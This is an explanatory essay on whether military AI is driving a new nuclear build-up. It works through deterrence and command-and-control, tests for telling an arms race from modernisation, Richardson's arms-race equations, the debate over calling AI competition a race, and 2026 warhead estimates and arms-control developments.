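# Is AI fuelling a new nuclear arms race? How to judge the evidence on surveillance, cyber operations, autonomy and decision support

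## How nuclear deterrence works and where AI enters it

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They are enlarging or upgrading their arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) found that all nine have also shown interest in bringing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces. Together, these developments look like a new nuclear arms race, a competition in which rivals build up military power unusually fast, largely in response to each other.

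The claim that AI is fuelling a new nuclear arms race raises three separate questions: whether there is a nuclear build-up, whether there is a race in military AI, and whether the AI race is causing the nuclear build-up. A state may add warheads for reasons unrelated to AI, and two armies may compete over drones without changing their nuclear forces. Anyone who claims that AI drives the build-up needs to explain how, and the most likely mechanism is AI's effect on deterrence.

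### Retaliation and the weapons that survive

Deterrence prevents an attack by convincing the attacker that it will fail or that retaliation will outweigh any gain. Strategists call these deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment, a distinction that Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 2* (2025) takes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Nuclear deterrence relies chiefly on punishment. After Hiroshima, Bernard Brodie, then an analyst at Yale, agreed with many of the scientists who had built the bomb that cities had no defence against it, but he rejected their conclusion that whoever struck first would win a nuclear war. He argued that an aggressor who faced retaliation would suffer too much destruction for victory to be worth having, so a country's most urgent task was to make sure it could hit back.

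Deterrence is harder than it sounds because it requires a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate. In 1941 the US Army lined up its B-17 bombers wing tip to wing tip at Clark Field in the Philippines, hoping to deter Japan, but they made an attractive target and Japan struck them on the ground. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) applied the same lesson to hydrogen bombs. A journalist had written that ten such bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten aircraft stood at separate sites in extremely strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. He listed six hurdles for a second-strike force. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision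 to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there and destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

Nobody can prove that nuclear deterrence has kept the peace, because we can't know whether a war would have happened without it. But governments plan as though it has, and AI might upset those plans.

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), name three protections against it. A state can put its weapons in hardened silos, move and hide them, or own a great many. They estimate that in 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and that better guidance has since raised the figure to about 90 per cent. If an attacker aimed one warhead at each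 of 200 silos, 182 would remain at the old accuracy and 20 at the new one. With two warheads per silo at the new accuracy, only 2 would remain if the warheads fail independently, and a defender who wanted 20 left would need 2,000 silos. This calculation leaves out a good deal, such as the chance that the defender fires before the warheads land, but it shows why a state that fears counterforce may want more weapons.

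The launchers differ in how well they would survive an attack. Since the early 1960s the United States has kept a "triad" of land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

- Silos do not move. An enemy knows where they are and needs only accuracy and enough warheads. A missile on a truck escapes that problem for as long as nobody can find the truck.
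- Submarines hide in deep water. The Obama administration judged them the most survivable part of the triad, as the Congressional Research Service (2021) records. Yet Lieber and Press note that during periods of the Cold War the United States managed to trail every Soviet missile submarine at sea.
- Bombers are easy to destroy on the runway, but crews can scatter them and take off in a crisis, and commanders can call them back. Nobody can recall a missile.

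### From warning to launch

Nuclear weapons that survive an attack are useless if no order reaches them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack, decide what to do and send orders to nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a patchwork of more than 250 components that must meet an "always/never" requirement, meaning that the forces can always carry out a president's launch order and that no weapon ever goes off by accident or without such an order.

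The American sequence is the best documented. It begins with sensors: infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile along its course. Assessment comes next. Officers combine the data and look for agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, a practice that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes under the name "dual phenomenology". Its purpose is to keep one faulty instrument from passing for a war. (In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge a satellite's false alarm largely on instinct.)

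If the warning holds up, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, who describe the attack and the options. The president alone decides, and can choose a prepared war plan or, if there is time, ask for another. To give the order, he proves his identity with codes from a card he carries and passes the instruction to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces. Crews then launch the weapons from silos, submarines and aircraft.

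A president has very little time to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts give the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and choose. The pressure is greatest under launch on warning, when a leader means to fire before the silos and the command system are hit. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and answer with whatever remains, an option that Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, says current US policy leaves open. Riding out an attack is a real choice only for a state that trusts both its second-strike force and its communications. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* argued in 1959 that the control system has to survive the attack it is meant to deter, which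 is one reason the United States keeps airborne command posts.

### Stability and the security dilemma

"Strategic stability" has many meanings. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) adopts a narrow one with two parts. Crisis stability exists when no one gains by using nuclear weapons first, and arms-race stability exists when no one gains by building more of them. This definition has some standing on both sides of the former Cold War divide. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), from the Russian research institute PIR Center, starts from the same wording and finds it close to that of a Soviet-US joint statement.

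The risk of an arms race and the risk of early nuclear use in a crisis don't always rise together. A state that sends more missile submarines to sea has less reason to fire early in a crisis, because it can wait and still retaliate, but its rival may match the extra warheads. A state that keeps a few exposed missiles on high alert adds little to an arms race but makes every crisis more dangerous.

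The security dilemma underlies both. Steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond, partly because it is hard to infer a state's intentions from its weapons. Wohlstetter noted this in 1960, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*. He wrote that a force that could blunt a clumsy attack, but could not survive a well-planned one, might look as if its owner meant to strike first. In the familiar modern case of missile defence, a system its owner sees as a shield looks to a rival like a means of intercepting the few missiles that would survive a first strike.

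Boulanin and colleagues extend the argument to AI and suggest that the technology could have these effects even if it does not work. A state need only believe that a rival's investment in AI, even outside the nuclear programme, will some day threaten its ability to retaliate. It might then raise the alert level of its weapons or automate part of its launch procedure, either of which would reduce crisis stability. Or it might enlarge its arsenal, which would connect a race in AI to a nuclear build-up. This was reasoning in 2020 about what states could do, and evidence is needed to establish whether any state has done it.

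### What "AI" covers

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "AI" for very different kinds of software. The oldest kind follows rules that engineers write and always gives the same answer to the same input. The United States and the Soviet Union put it into their nuclear systems during the Cold War. An extreme example is Perimetr, which the Soviet Union deployed in 1985 and Western writers call the Dead Hand. By the usual account, it would pass launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker if someone had switched the system on, a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, and the link to the General Staff was dead.

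In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, and the program adjusts itself until it can pick out the statistical patterns in them. In the past decade this has made computers good at recognising speech, objects in images, and the acoustic or electromagnetic signature of a vessel or a radar. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that people have difficulty seeing how such a system reached its answer, and that there is very little data from real nuclear crises to train it on.

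Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also built with machine learning but are much more general. A single model can summarise intelligence reports, write computer code and produce arguments for a course of action. These models developed from a design that Google introduced in 2017 and are trained on enormous amounts of text and, increasingly, images and sound. An agent is a language model with access to software tools and permission to carry out a multi-step task by itself.

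Studies of AI and nuclear weapons from even two years ago describe much weaker systems than today's. In December 2026 the strongest models often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how a model supervised by one engineer moved about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5) announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Performance is still uneven. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard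 Epoch AI expects of its own staff on any task drawn from its work. Skill at mathematics and code is also little evidence of judgement in a nuclear crisis, for which there is no comparable test.

### Where AI meets the chain

Five military uses of AI matter here, including decision support and autonomy. Decision support is software that sorts information, makes predictions or recommends options, while a person makes the decision. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as finding or attacking a target, without a person directing each step.

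| Use of AI | Where it meets the NC3 chain | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Before the chain starts, in the search for a rival's missiles and submarines | How many weapons would survive a first strike |
| Early warning | Sensors and assessment | How quickly and how reliably officers recognise an attack |
| Decision support | Conference and decision, and the war plans prepared beforehand | Which options leaders see and how long they have to weigh them |
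| Cyber operations | Any link that carries data | Whether warnings are true and orders arrive |
| Autonomy | Launch and delivery, and the hunt for submarines outside the chain | How far weapons can reach and how safely a rival's submarines can hide |

Messmer argues that AI could help crisis stability by analysing warning data faster, which would give leaders more time, but that a false alarm from a system nobody can explain would harm it. Cortino and Murphy warn that the victim of a cyber operation could mistake AI-enabled harassment of one subsystem for an attack on its forces, and might blame the wrong country.

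Dumbacher expects less AI in the American nuclear command chain than the headlines imply. Most of the current upgrades replace analog equipment with digital, and AI is more likely to be used in planning, merging intelligence data and early warning. But a state can use AI to threaten a rival's deterrent without putting any into its own nuclear command. A navy may train software to pick submarines out of ocean noise only for conventional war, but the same software could affect whether a rival that keeps most of its warheads at sea is able to retaliate.

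## How to tell an arms race from ordinary modernisation

Armed forces routinely replace old weapons, usually with better ones. Two hostile states that both do this can appear to be racing even if neither pays much attention to the other. An arms race must therefore involve more than growth or improvement, and scholars have disagreed since at least the 1950s about what else it involves.

### What scholars mean by the term

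In a 1958 essay, the political scientist Samuel Huntington described the arms race as a fairly modern phenomenon in which the military preparations of two states are "intimately and directly interrelated". He tried to establish when such races lead to war and when they substitute for it.

*The Arms Race Phenomenon*, a 1971 article by the strategist Colin Gray, defined an arms race in terms that became widely used. There must be two or more parties who see each other as adversaries, are rapidly increasing or improving their weapons, and shape their forces with general attention to what the others have done and may do next. "General attention" is a low bar, because almost any defence ministry watches its rivals, even if it is building weapons for other reasons.

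Michael Wallace proposed a stricter definition in 1979, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) adopts. It covers only states of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, and competition between them, not domestic politics, must cause the growth. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25.

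Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks instead whether building up is the best way for a state to protect itself. If a state's situation requires more weapons, arming is its best policy even if war follows. A build-up that doesn't suit its situation leaves the state less safe, and Glaser regards these "suboptimal" races as the dangerous ones. On this view, finding that two states are in an arms race doesn't settle whether either should stop.

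Some scholars doubt that a clear boundary exists. Perlego's *The Arms Race*, a collection of book excerpts, describes Barry Buzan's view that arms racing and "maintenance of the military status quo" are opposite ends of a spectrum, with a grey area between them. Buzan warned that fast technical change blurs the boundary, because states have to keep upgrading just to avoid falling behind. This problem clearly applies to AI, which is changing quickly.

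Gray (1982) himself suggested in *Understanding the Arms Race* that the concept might be "mainly metaphor", though he insisted in the same paper that the superpowers were in an arms race, with the United States jogging and the Soviet Union running. Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023) report in *A Misleading Metaphor* that, after 25 years of scholarship that included his own definition, he concluded that nobody could define the term usefully. His doubts are a good reason to distrust a simple yes or no, but they are less of a problem for someone who breaks the idea into parts and judges the evidence for each.

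### The four tests

Gray's definition tests whether the states are rivals and how fast they are arming. Huntington and Wallace add a test of response, because they require a causal connection between the two sides' build-ups. None of them required a link to nuclear weapons, but the claim that AI is driving a nuclear build-up does.

The rivalry, pace and response tests apply separately to warheads and to military AI. A build-up is an arms race if it passes all three. If it passes only the rivalry and pace tests, the two states may just be modernising at the same time.

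| Test | Evidence that would pass it | Evidence that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Strategies, budget requests or leaders' statements on both sides give the other side as the reason for a programme | One side is preparing against somebody else, or buys mainly to keep factories open |
| Pace | Forces or spending grow well above their long-run rate after inflation, or new kinds of weapon make the old ones obsolete unusually quickly | Roughly one-for-one replacement, on a normal schedule |
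| Response | A state changes its plans after learning of a rival's move, and documents or timing connect the two | The programme began before the rival's move, or continues unchanged after the rival stops |
| Nuclear link | A state changes its warhead numbers, alert levels or launch rules because of AI, its own or a rival's | Military AI grows while nuclear plans stay the same, or nuclear plans change for reasons unrelated to AI |

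Evidence of rivalry is easy to find and proves little by itself. Officials who want money have reason to name a frightening enemy. Gray granted that the superpowers had each identified the other as their main adversary, followed each other's programmes almost desperately and kept careful track of the balance, but denied that these facts alone made an arms race. Real rivals may also have little at stake. In the late nineteenth century Chile and Argentina bought warships against each other, largely for the prestige of being the strongest republic in South America. According to a history that Perlego excerpts, they could end the contest quickly and peacefully because neither had a vital interest at stake. A lack of declared rivalry also proves little, since a secretive government may not say whom it is arming against.

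The result of the pace test depends heavily on how pace is measured, even though it seems the most objective of the tests. *The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (Jennings, 1974) shows how much. Jennings, a US Army colonel at the National War College, complained that nobody had made "arms race" measurable, and used Huntington's definition to do so. Armaments had to grow by at least 5 per cent a year for at least three years, and the adversary had to show a matching increase within a year, plus whatever time it needed to develop the weapons.

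Whether the American and Soviet build-up counts as an arms race depends on the measure and the years chosen. Between 1947 and 1973 American military spending grew by about 6 per cent a year. Soviet spending grew by 5 per cent a year on the announced figures and 7 per cent on Western estimates, so the period as a whole only just counted as a race. Measured as a share of national output, it did not look like one. Jennings judged overall that there was an intense race from 1949 to 1953 and a moderate one from 1961 to 1968. By Wallace's thresholds, growth of 6 per cent a year is much closer to normal peacetime behaviour than to a race.

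Some of Jennings's choices were also guesses. American spending rose during the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He had to decide how much of the increase threatened the Soviet Union, and he excluded half of it.

Spending figures and weapon counts can also miss improvements in quality. A count of warheads would not show the jump in missile accuracy that Lieber and Press describe. Jennings tried to account for such improvements with a separate test for qualitative races, in which new kinds of weapon make the old ones obsolete about every five years. Before the Second World War, such changes came about every ten or twenty years. Software is hard to fit into this test because an update can change what a weapon does without replacing it.

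Response matters most to the argument and is the hardest to establish. Gray noted in 1971 that it is extremely difficult to separate decisions a government takes because of a rival from those it takes for domestic reasons. A Cold War case shows how the evidence can mislead. Around 1970, American critics of Safeguard, a planned missile defence system, predicted that the Soviet Union would respond with forces able to defeat it. The Soviet Union did deploy forces well suited to defeating it, even though the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had cut Safeguard short. Gray concluded that Soviet planners had wanted the means to destroy American missiles all along. Harold Brown, the US defense secretary in the late 1970s, made the point more generally: "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build."

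Analysts can just as easily miss a real response if they look only for imitation. A state that faces better missile defences may buy decoys or submarines instead of defences of its own, and it may do so ten years later. Gray thought the superpowers did react to each other, but mostly at two levels. Large changes in one side's total budget eventually changed the other's, and engineers designed countermeasures against specific weapons. He found much less reaction between one side's major programmes and the other's, which is where people usually look.

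The main risk in judging the nuclear link is mistaking coincidence for cause. Military AI and nuclear arsenals can grow in the same years because relations between the great powers are bad, without either causing the other. A plausible mechanism is not enough to show that AI is the cause. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in 2026, lists arms racing among the ways in which AI makes nuclear war more likely, even though its author expects no government to hand launch decisions to a machine. Supporting that claim would take a case in which a government changed a nuclear plan because of AI. Secrecy makes such cases hard to find, especially for alert levels and launch rules, so failing to find one there is weaker evidence against a link than failing to find one in budgets.

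### Richardson's model

The best-known formal account of response comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who tried it out on military budgets from before the First World War. It consists of two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- x and y are the two sides' levels of military spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change.
- k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's spending.
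- a and b measure the burden, meaning how strongly the cost of a side's own forces holds it back.
- g and h stand for grievance or ambition. They are the pressure to arm that would remain if neither side had any weapons.

Spending stops changing when the right-hand sides of both equations are zero. Solving them together gives x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). If g and h are positive, these levels are positive only when ab, the product of the two burdens, is greater than kl, the product of the two reactions. The build-up settles down under the same condition.

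Suppose the burden terms a and b are both 0.3, the grievance terms g and h are both 1, and each side reacts mildly to the other's spending, with k = l = 0.2. Then ab is 0.09 and kl is 0.04, and each side's spending settles at 0.5/0.05 = 10. At that level the rival's spending adds 2 a year, the burden subtracts 3 and grievance adds 1, so spending doesn't change. If both sides reached 20, the yearly change would be 4 − 6 + 1 = −1, and spending would fall back.

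If both sides react more strongly, with k = l = 0.4, the product kl rises to 0.16, which is more than 0.09. Two states that each spend 10 then want to add 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 a year, and at 20 they want to add 3, so the increases grow as spending rises. Ten years after starting at 10, each would be spending about 44. The equations put no limit on this growth, but in practice an empty treasury, a treaty or a war would stop it.

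In the settled case, each side spends 10. Without reaction (k = l = 0), each would stop at 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Mutual reaction has therefore tripled their spending without a runaway spiral, so a build-up can pass the response test and still level off. But the level of spending alone doesn't prove a response, because two states that ignore each other (k = l = 0) and have a stronger domestic push (g = h = 3) also end up at 3/0.3 = 10.

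This is one reason the model is hard to test, and it generally fits real data poorly. It assumes that each side's sensitivity to the other stays constant, but leaders, doctrines and economies change. It also assumes that states react only to a rival's current spending and never plan ahead. Soviet planners worked in five-year cycles, and Gray described the result as a war machine that lumbered rather than thrusting and parrying as the theory predicted. The model includes only two sides, whereas China, for example, may be arming with the United States, Russia and India all in mind. Spending is also hard to measure. Secret Soviet budgets, for example, are difficult to convert from roubles to dollars.

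Costlow and colleagues describe two classified American studies that looked for a tight connection between the superpowers' programmes and found none. The first, which Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe finished for RAND in 1973, found that reactions were sluggish and episodic, and so varied that "no general theory or model of interaction covers them satisfactorily". The second, the Pentagon's own history of the competition, completed in 1981, found that the two sides did not imitate each other and responded slowly and selectively. Interviews with Soviet officials after the Cold War pointed to a domestic cause, the Military Industrial Commission, which wanted steady work for its weapons plants. In Richardson's model, much of what looked like a reaction to the rival's arms (k) came from motives independent of them (g).

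Costlow and colleagues want the United States to adjust its nuclear forces without fear of setting off a race, and this evidence is convenient for their case. But they accept that rivals' arsenals are one factor in such decisions, so one country's arsenal still influences another's, though slowly and loosely.

The model does better in some cases. *Lewis F Richardson*, published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, cites the economist Ron Smith for evidence that models of this kind describe military spending in India and Pakistan well. Smith thinks the equations most naturally describe hostile neighbours like these. Military AI is a much less promising subject, because nobody has a good figure for x when the software is part of aircraft, satellites and office systems that armies buy for other reasons.

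### The dispute over calling AI competition an arms race

In a 2015 open letter, prominent AI and robotics researchers warned that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Both critics of military AI and officials who wanted more of it adopted the phrase "arms race". Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, replied in 2021 that there was no such race.

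One of Scharre's objections is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, had compared it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, in contrast to a missile, a submarine or a tank. Scharre adds that its largest effects on national power may come from civilian uses, through productivity and growth, as early industrialisation made European states powerful. Mecklin (2019), in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, quotes a similar argument from Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge, that technological competition across whole economies, as well as warfare, "is not really an arms race".

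This is right about AI as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a race in particular military uses. The steam turbine had many civilian uses, yet Britain and Germany still raced to build battleships powered by it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tended to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition in general, for the reason that Roff and Scharre give. They also agreed that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military applications, and Hatz cites a 2022 work that Scharre co-wrote among those that accept this.

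Scharre's other objection is that the United States and China don't meet Wallace's spending threshold, because AI research took up less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget in 2020. He accepts that the two countries are close enough in strength, and entangled enough, to meet Wallace's conditions for rivals. But Wallace's threshold concerns the growth of military spending, and a small share for AI doesn't show that growth is slow. If AI's share is under 1 per cent, AI spending could double in a year and raise the total by less than 1 per cent, so Wallace's measure would barely change. Measuring the growth of AI spending alone can mislead in the other direction, since any programme that starts near zero can double several times and remain small. Neither figure is enough to identify an arms race without evidence about what the money bought and whether a rival's purchases prompted it.

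Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma. He worries that a state will automate more of its operations because its rival has, until combat moves too fast for people to control. He is willing to call this an "arms race in speed", in the looser sense that biologists use for predators and prey. This would go a long way towards meeting the response test, because each state would be changing its forces in response to the other, even if their budgets stayed almost the same.

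Part of the disagreement is about the effects of using the term "arms race". Roff argues that framing the rivalry in military terms could lead to policies that escalate it, and Scharre fears that militaries which believe they are in a race will skimp on testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect before it caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from schedules and a funding deadline, not from a foreign rival, so the case shows that haste can be dangerous but not that talk of a race causes haste. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, which Haydn Belfield co-wrote, adds that such claims have often rested on exaggerated fears of what the other side has. These are good reasons to use the term carefully, but they don't help determine whether it is accurate.

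The spending objection is weaker in 2026, but it has not been refuted. Scharre wrote that military AI spending was too small to count as an arms race "at least at present". *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...* (Bego, 2026) has since described a boom in investment in defence technology and in "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications. The sums may therefore no longer be trivial. However, in a later interview that Rodriguez summarises, Scharre still put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget and called the contest an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed forces best able to use the technology.

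Bego also says that the boundary between civil and military technology is blurring, which makes any budget share harder to interpret. According to CNAS (2018), private firms invested more than ten times as much in AI in North America in 2016 as the US government spent on its unclassified AI programmes. An army that licenses a commercial model pays a small part of what it cost to develop, so the army's budget understates the capability it has gained. Counting the developer's whole investment as military spending would be a worse error in the other direction, because most of that money goes into products for civilians.

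## The nuclear build-up and the reasons given for it

In January 2026 the nine nuclear-armed states had an estimated 12,187 warheads, 54 fewer than a year earlier. However, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the SIPRI Yearbook's annual survey of arsenals, estimates that the number in military stockpiles and available for use rose by roughly 130, to about 9,745. About 4,012 of these were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, and nearly all of those belonged to Russia or the United States.

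### Why the total falls while usable forces grow

The total includes warheads that a state has retired but not yet dismantled. During 2025 the number of retired American and Russian warheads fell by 265. Kristensen and Korda listed up to 80 retired French warheads that had no entry for the previous year, so the recorded number of retired warheads fell by only 185. Stockpiles grew by 131, so the overall total fell by 54. Dismantling is slowing, and according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) the total is likely to start rising in the coming years.

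| State | Usable warheads, January 2025 | January 2026 | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | Could load more warheads on each missile |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | Could load more warheads; a new sea-launched cruise missile might bring the first significant increase since 1996 |
| China | 600 | 620 | Growing, and might pass 1,000 by 2030 |
| France | 290 | 290 | President Macron ordered an increase in March 2026 |
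| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | The government raised its ceiling to 260 in 2021 |
| India | 180 | 190 | Growing, with more long-range missiles that can reach China |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Likely to grow over the next decade |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Modernising its missiles |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | Has material for at least 30 more |

Stockpiles have grown by less than the reported increase of 131 warheads. Russia accounts for 91 of these, largely because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate of its non-strategic weapons, the shorter-range ones that its army, navy and air force would use in a regional war. China, India and North Korea account for the other 40, an increase of about 0.4 per cent in the world's usable warheads.

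SIPRI considers China's arsenal the fastest-growing of the nine, but 20 warheads is a rise of only about 3 per cent. China would have to add 95 a year to reach 1,000 by January 2030, and even then it would have about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now. But by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and it could have at least as many of the missiles by the end of the decade. How many of the new silos are full is uncertain. Kristensen and Korda cite a Pentagon figure of more than 100 missiles in three large silo fields, while SIPRI's press release refers to hundreds. There is no public evidence that any of them carries a nuclear warhead.

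The American and Russian programmes mostly replace old weapons, and they are late. Sentinel, the next American land-based missile, is at least four years behind schedule and about 81 per cent over its original cost, though the extra money buys no additional missiles. The first of the new Columbia-class submarines is 17 months behind. Russia's Sarmat heavy missile is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. Overruns like Sentinel's are a problem for any pace test that relies on spending, because a badly run contract raises the budget, just as an arms race does.

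### The end of New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning warheads for long-range missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

The dispute that ended it had little to do with technology. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) recounts that Moscow offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says the two main obstacles to an extension were the war in Ukraine and American concern that China's build-up had left the US arsenal too small. China has little reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, as Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks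 on nuclear risks* (2026) points out.

In February *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Russian officials said the two governments were not in contact on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington organisation that promotes arms control agreements. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits on nuclear weapons (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

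The treaty's end matters because both countries own many more warheads than they deploy. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States has about 1,370 warheads on its land-based and submarine missiles and another 1,325 in storage that would fit them. It could nearly double the number on its missiles without making new warheads. Russia has about 1,600 on its missiles and could add some 420. Neither country can do this quickly, but Congress has begun to prepare for it. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that Congress has funded the reopening of missile tubes on submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for extra warheads on Minuteman III, the current land-based missile. SIPRI says that advocates of these steps present them as a reaction to China's new deployments, so the steps are better evidence that the United States is responding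 to a rival than anything in the older replacement programmes.

Analysts will also find it harder to measure future changes in the two arsenals, because the treaty required both sides to declare their deployed forces and those declarations have stopped.

### What officials say they are building for

The American programme to replace the country's nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers took shape under President Obama in the early 2010s, mainly because the existing ones were wearing out. The B-52H bomber had been in service since 1961. Officials have since also cited Russian and Chinese modernisation, which the Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 gave as its reason for calling for a low-yield submarine warhead and the new cruise missile, as Shephard Media's *With Russia and China in mind, US nuclear review* records. By March 2026 Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary at the Pentagon, was telling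 Congress that China's "strategic nuclear breakout" had left the United States with two nuclear peers to deter at once (National Institute for Public Policy, *Documentation 6.2*, 2026). Rivalry with China can explain what Washington has added since 2018 and may add next, but not the original decision to replace the old weapons.

Washington may not try to match China's nuclear build-up either. The Arms Control Association reported in August 2026 that a Pentagon review would play down "damage limitation", the requirement that American forces be able to destroy or intercept an enemy's nuclear weapons. That requirement grows with the enemy's arsenal, so it has steadily driven demand for more warheads. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other. The review instead favours smaller tactical weapons, which have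 their own dangers. Members of Congress who want a larger force dislike the review.

China has never said when or why it decided to build its silo fields. Independent researchers found them on satellite images in 2021, so Chinese leaders must have decided by then. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, restates the official position that China keeps its forces at the minimum it needs and never takes part in arms races. It also says that China is improving early warning, command and control, speed of response, survivability and the ability of its missiles to penetrate defences. It blames "a certain country", plainly the United States, for seeking absolute superiority.

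This white paper comes closer than the other official statements to naming AI as a cause. It lists missile defence and the military use of space, cyberspace and AI as developments that are "reshaping the traditional strategic offense-defense dynamic". But it doesn't connect AI to the silos or to any number of warheads, and the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that it gave only a limited view of the reasons for the build-up. This white paper also appeared at least four years after the decision. The defence white paper of July 2019 is a better guide to Chinese thinking at the time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* (2019), Beijing used it to complain about American additions in "nuclear, outer space, cyber and missile defense", a list that does not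 include AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* shows that China's arms-control papers of 1995 and 2005 had no chapter on AI.

On the morning of the November summit, Trump told Fox News that China would stop its nuclear build-up if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons. If he is right, China's leaders are worried about the size of the American arsenal. But presidents are not reliable sources on their rivals' motives, and Perry World House still calls China's motives uncertain.

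Russia gave its reasons more openly. On 1 March 2018 President Putin presented the Sarmat missile, the Avangard glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile now called Burevestnik and a nuclear-powered torpedo now called Poseidon. He said Russia was developing them in response to American missile defences and Washington's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. All four were already under development. Only Avangard is in service, on 12 launchers. Russia claims that Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in October 2025, but Kristensen and Korda think it is still several years from deployment.

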